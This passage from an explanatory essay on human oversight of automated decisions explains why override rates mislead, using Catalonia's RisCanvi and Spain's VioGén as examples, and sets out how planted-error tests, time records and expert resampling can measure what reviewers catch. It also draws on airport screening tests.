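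Accountability is the weakest part of the reply, because it is close to what Green fears. The EDPS uses researcher Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system's failure, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. Holding reviewers responsible is fair only if they had the time, information and power to do better.

The right to contest a decision is more promising. Laux distinguishes first-degree oversight, by people who can influence a decision as it is made, from second-degree oversight, by people who audit it or hear an appeal afterwards. An appeal can add private information from the person who knows the case best. But people appeal only against decisions that they know about and that go against them, so a child at risk will not appeal against a risk score that is too low.

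#### Building in distrust

Laux suggests designing oversight on the assumption that reviewers and auditors will sometimes be incompetent or have bad incentives, much as democracies limit the power of officials. He calls this *institutionalised distrust* and derives six principles from it:

- justify the system and its oversight, with evidence where possible
- rotate the people who audit it
- have several people make important decisions
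- limit what any one institution may decide
- let people challenge decisions in court
- be open about how the oversight works

Some of these can conflict. Rotation makes auditors less dependent on pleasing one client, Laux notes, but may also prevent them from becoming experts.

The principles come from political theory rather than trials, and their effect depends on details such as whether an override needs one reviewer or two. Openness is probably the most useful principle, at least in the EDPS's version, which includes publishing the results of tests of human oversight. Without those results, outsiders can't tell whether reviewers catch errors or just sign off on the system's decisions.

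### Why an override rate proves little

Organisations that publish a figure often report how frequently reviewers disagree with the machine. This is easy to count, but it doesn't show whether reviewers disagreed in the right cases.

Suppose two offices each review 1,000 recommendations, 40 of which are wrong, and each overrides 32.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 3.2% | 3.2% |
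| Wrong recommendations corrected | 32 | 0 |
| Correct recommendations made wrong | 0 | 32 |
| Errors after review | 8 | 72 |

Office A removes four-fifths of the errors, while office B nearly doubles them. Office A's record could still be poor if the eight errors it missed were the most harmful.

The 3.2% is the real figure for RisCanvi, the Catalan prison software. Agudo and colleagues cite it alongside an earlier finding that only 18% of the prisoners RisCanvi rated high-risk went on to reoffend. Together, the two figures make it seem as though officials approved ratings that were wrong four times out of five.

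That conclusion doesn't follow. The 3.2% covers all ratings, not just the high-risk ones. And a high-risk rating can be reasonable even if most people who receive it never reoffend. If 5% of the other prisoners reoffended (an invented figure), those rated high-risk would be more than three times as likely to reoffend. Officials couldn't have known which 18% would reoffend, and closer supervision may have kept some of the rest of that group from doing so.

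The 18% figure still matters because an official who reads "high risk" as "will probably reoffend" will treat many people too harshly. Agudo and colleagues point out that the software doesn't display the figure.

#### Domestic violence cases in Spain

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported domestic violence will be attacked again. The EDPS reports that, according to an external audit, officers followed the system's recommendation in 95% of cases.

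A missed error in VioGén's risk ratings can be fatal. In *An Algorithm Told Police She Was Safe. Then Her Husband Killed Her* (2024), the *New York Times* reported that since 2007, current or former partners had killed at least 247 women whom VioGén had assessed. In a judicial review of 98 of these killings, 55 of the women had been rated at negligible or low risk.

Those 55 deaths don't prove that the ratings were badly calculated. Suppose 85,000 women have low ratings and 1 in 10,000 of them is killed, while 15,000 have higher ratings and 5 in 10,000 of them are killed. Women with higher ratings are then five times as likely to be killed, but more than half of the deaths (about 8.5 out of 16) are still among women with low ratings, because there are so many more of them.

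They also don't show that officers should have overridden the system in all 55 cases. To judge the officers, an investigator would need to know what evidence they had at the time. If a woman had described a recent threat to kill her and the officer still accepted a low rating, the review failed. If nothing in the interview or the records suggested such danger, a more careful officer might have accepted the rating too.

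### Measuring what reviewers catch

A better test is to plant errors in reviewers' daily work, as researchers do in experiments. The organisation has to make sure the errors never take effect, for instance by using fictional cases or having the software restore the correct recommendation as soon as the reviewer has decided.

To find out whether reviewers catch the worst errors, the organisation should grade each planted error in advance by the harm it would cause. It should also grade how easy each error is to spot. Otherwise it can't tell whether reviewers missed serious errors because they were serious or because they were hard to spot. On a child-protection hotline, a mild error might be a score of 9 that should be 10. A serious one might be a low score for a family with five earlier reports that the software counted as zero. Both are fair tests because a worker could find the mistake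 in the records, whereas a forecast that merely turned out wrong would not be a fair test.

The test should report how often reviewers catch errors at each grade of harm. It should also report how often they override correct recommendations, graded by the harm of overturning them.

This takes more planted errors than one might expect. If reviewers catch 12 of 20 serious errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be from 39% to 78%. To have a good chance of detecting a difference between catch rates of 60% for mild errors and 40% for serious ones, the organisation would need about 95 of each. The planted errors should also differ from one another, since showing the same five to everyone would repeat the weakness of the percentile experiment.

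Langer, Dachselt and colleagues likewise propose measuring both how well people detect and override wrong outputs and the long-term results. The EDPS calls for standard measures so that regulators can tell whether human involvement corrects errors.

#### Time spent on each case

Time records are easy to collect and can show when human review is only a formality. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, which is too little time to read a medical file. Cigna disputed the account.

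A long review time is much weaker evidence of good review. In the coding experiment, participants spent longer on the defect that nearly everyone missed than on the one most people fixed. Time records are therefore best for setting a minimum review time, below which an organisation can assume no real check took place.

#### Following up accepted recommendations

Managers and courts tend to examine overrides, because somebody has to explain them. But the errors reviewers miss are among the recommendations they accept. An organisation can look for these errors by giving a random sample of the accepted cases to experts who see neither the machine's recommendation nor the reviewer's decision.

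Suppose reviewers handle 10,000 cases and override 300 recommendations. Experts judge all 300 again and find that 120 of the overrides corrected an error and 180 replaced a correct recommendation with a wrong one. They also judge 500 of the 9,700 accepted recommendations and find 5 errors, which suggests about 97 among all those accepted. Then:

**catch rate = 120 ÷ (120 + 97) = 55%**

The false-override rate is about 1.8%. With only five errors in the sample, the true catch rate could plausibly be between 35% and 79%.

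Later outcomes can help test reviewers' work too, but courts and agencies see them only for some decisions. They are also noisy, so they are better for comparing large groups of decisions than for judging whether one reviewer made a mistake.

### What airport security has learned

Airports already test luggage screeners during their ordinary work. Software called Threat Image Projection inserts pictures of weapons or bombs into X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable moments, then tells the screener whether they caught the threat. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) recommends similar exercises for people who oversee automated decisions, but gives no detection rates.

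In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover investigators from the US Department of Homeland Security had got mock explosives or banned weapons through airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. In one attempt, an investigator set off an alarm and staff searched him, but they missed the fake bomb taped to his back.

The investigators made only seventy attempts and may have known the checkpoints' weaknesses, so staff wouldn't necessarily miss 96% of real threats. But counting the items staff confiscated would never have revealed the problem. The investigators also tested the whole checkpoint, including the search after an alarm, whereas projected images test only the person at the screen. Tests of other reviewers should likewise cover every step through the correction of the error.

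Planting errors also changes the catch rate it is meant to measure. If 1 recommendation in 1,000 is wrong and an organisation plants 10 more, errors become 11 times as common, and people tend to catch a larger share of common targets than of rare ones. This helps while the planting continues, but the catch rate may fall if it stops. Reviewers may also learn what planted errors look like, or start to override too many recommendations if their employer rewards them only for catches.

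The most serious limit of testing with planted errors is that people can plant only the errors they have thought of. Allegheny County might never have tested its workers with a query that wrongly returned zero, because anyone who had thought of that fault would presumably have checked the queries first. Independent experts would have had a good chance of finding the fault by checking a sample of accepted scores against the original records.
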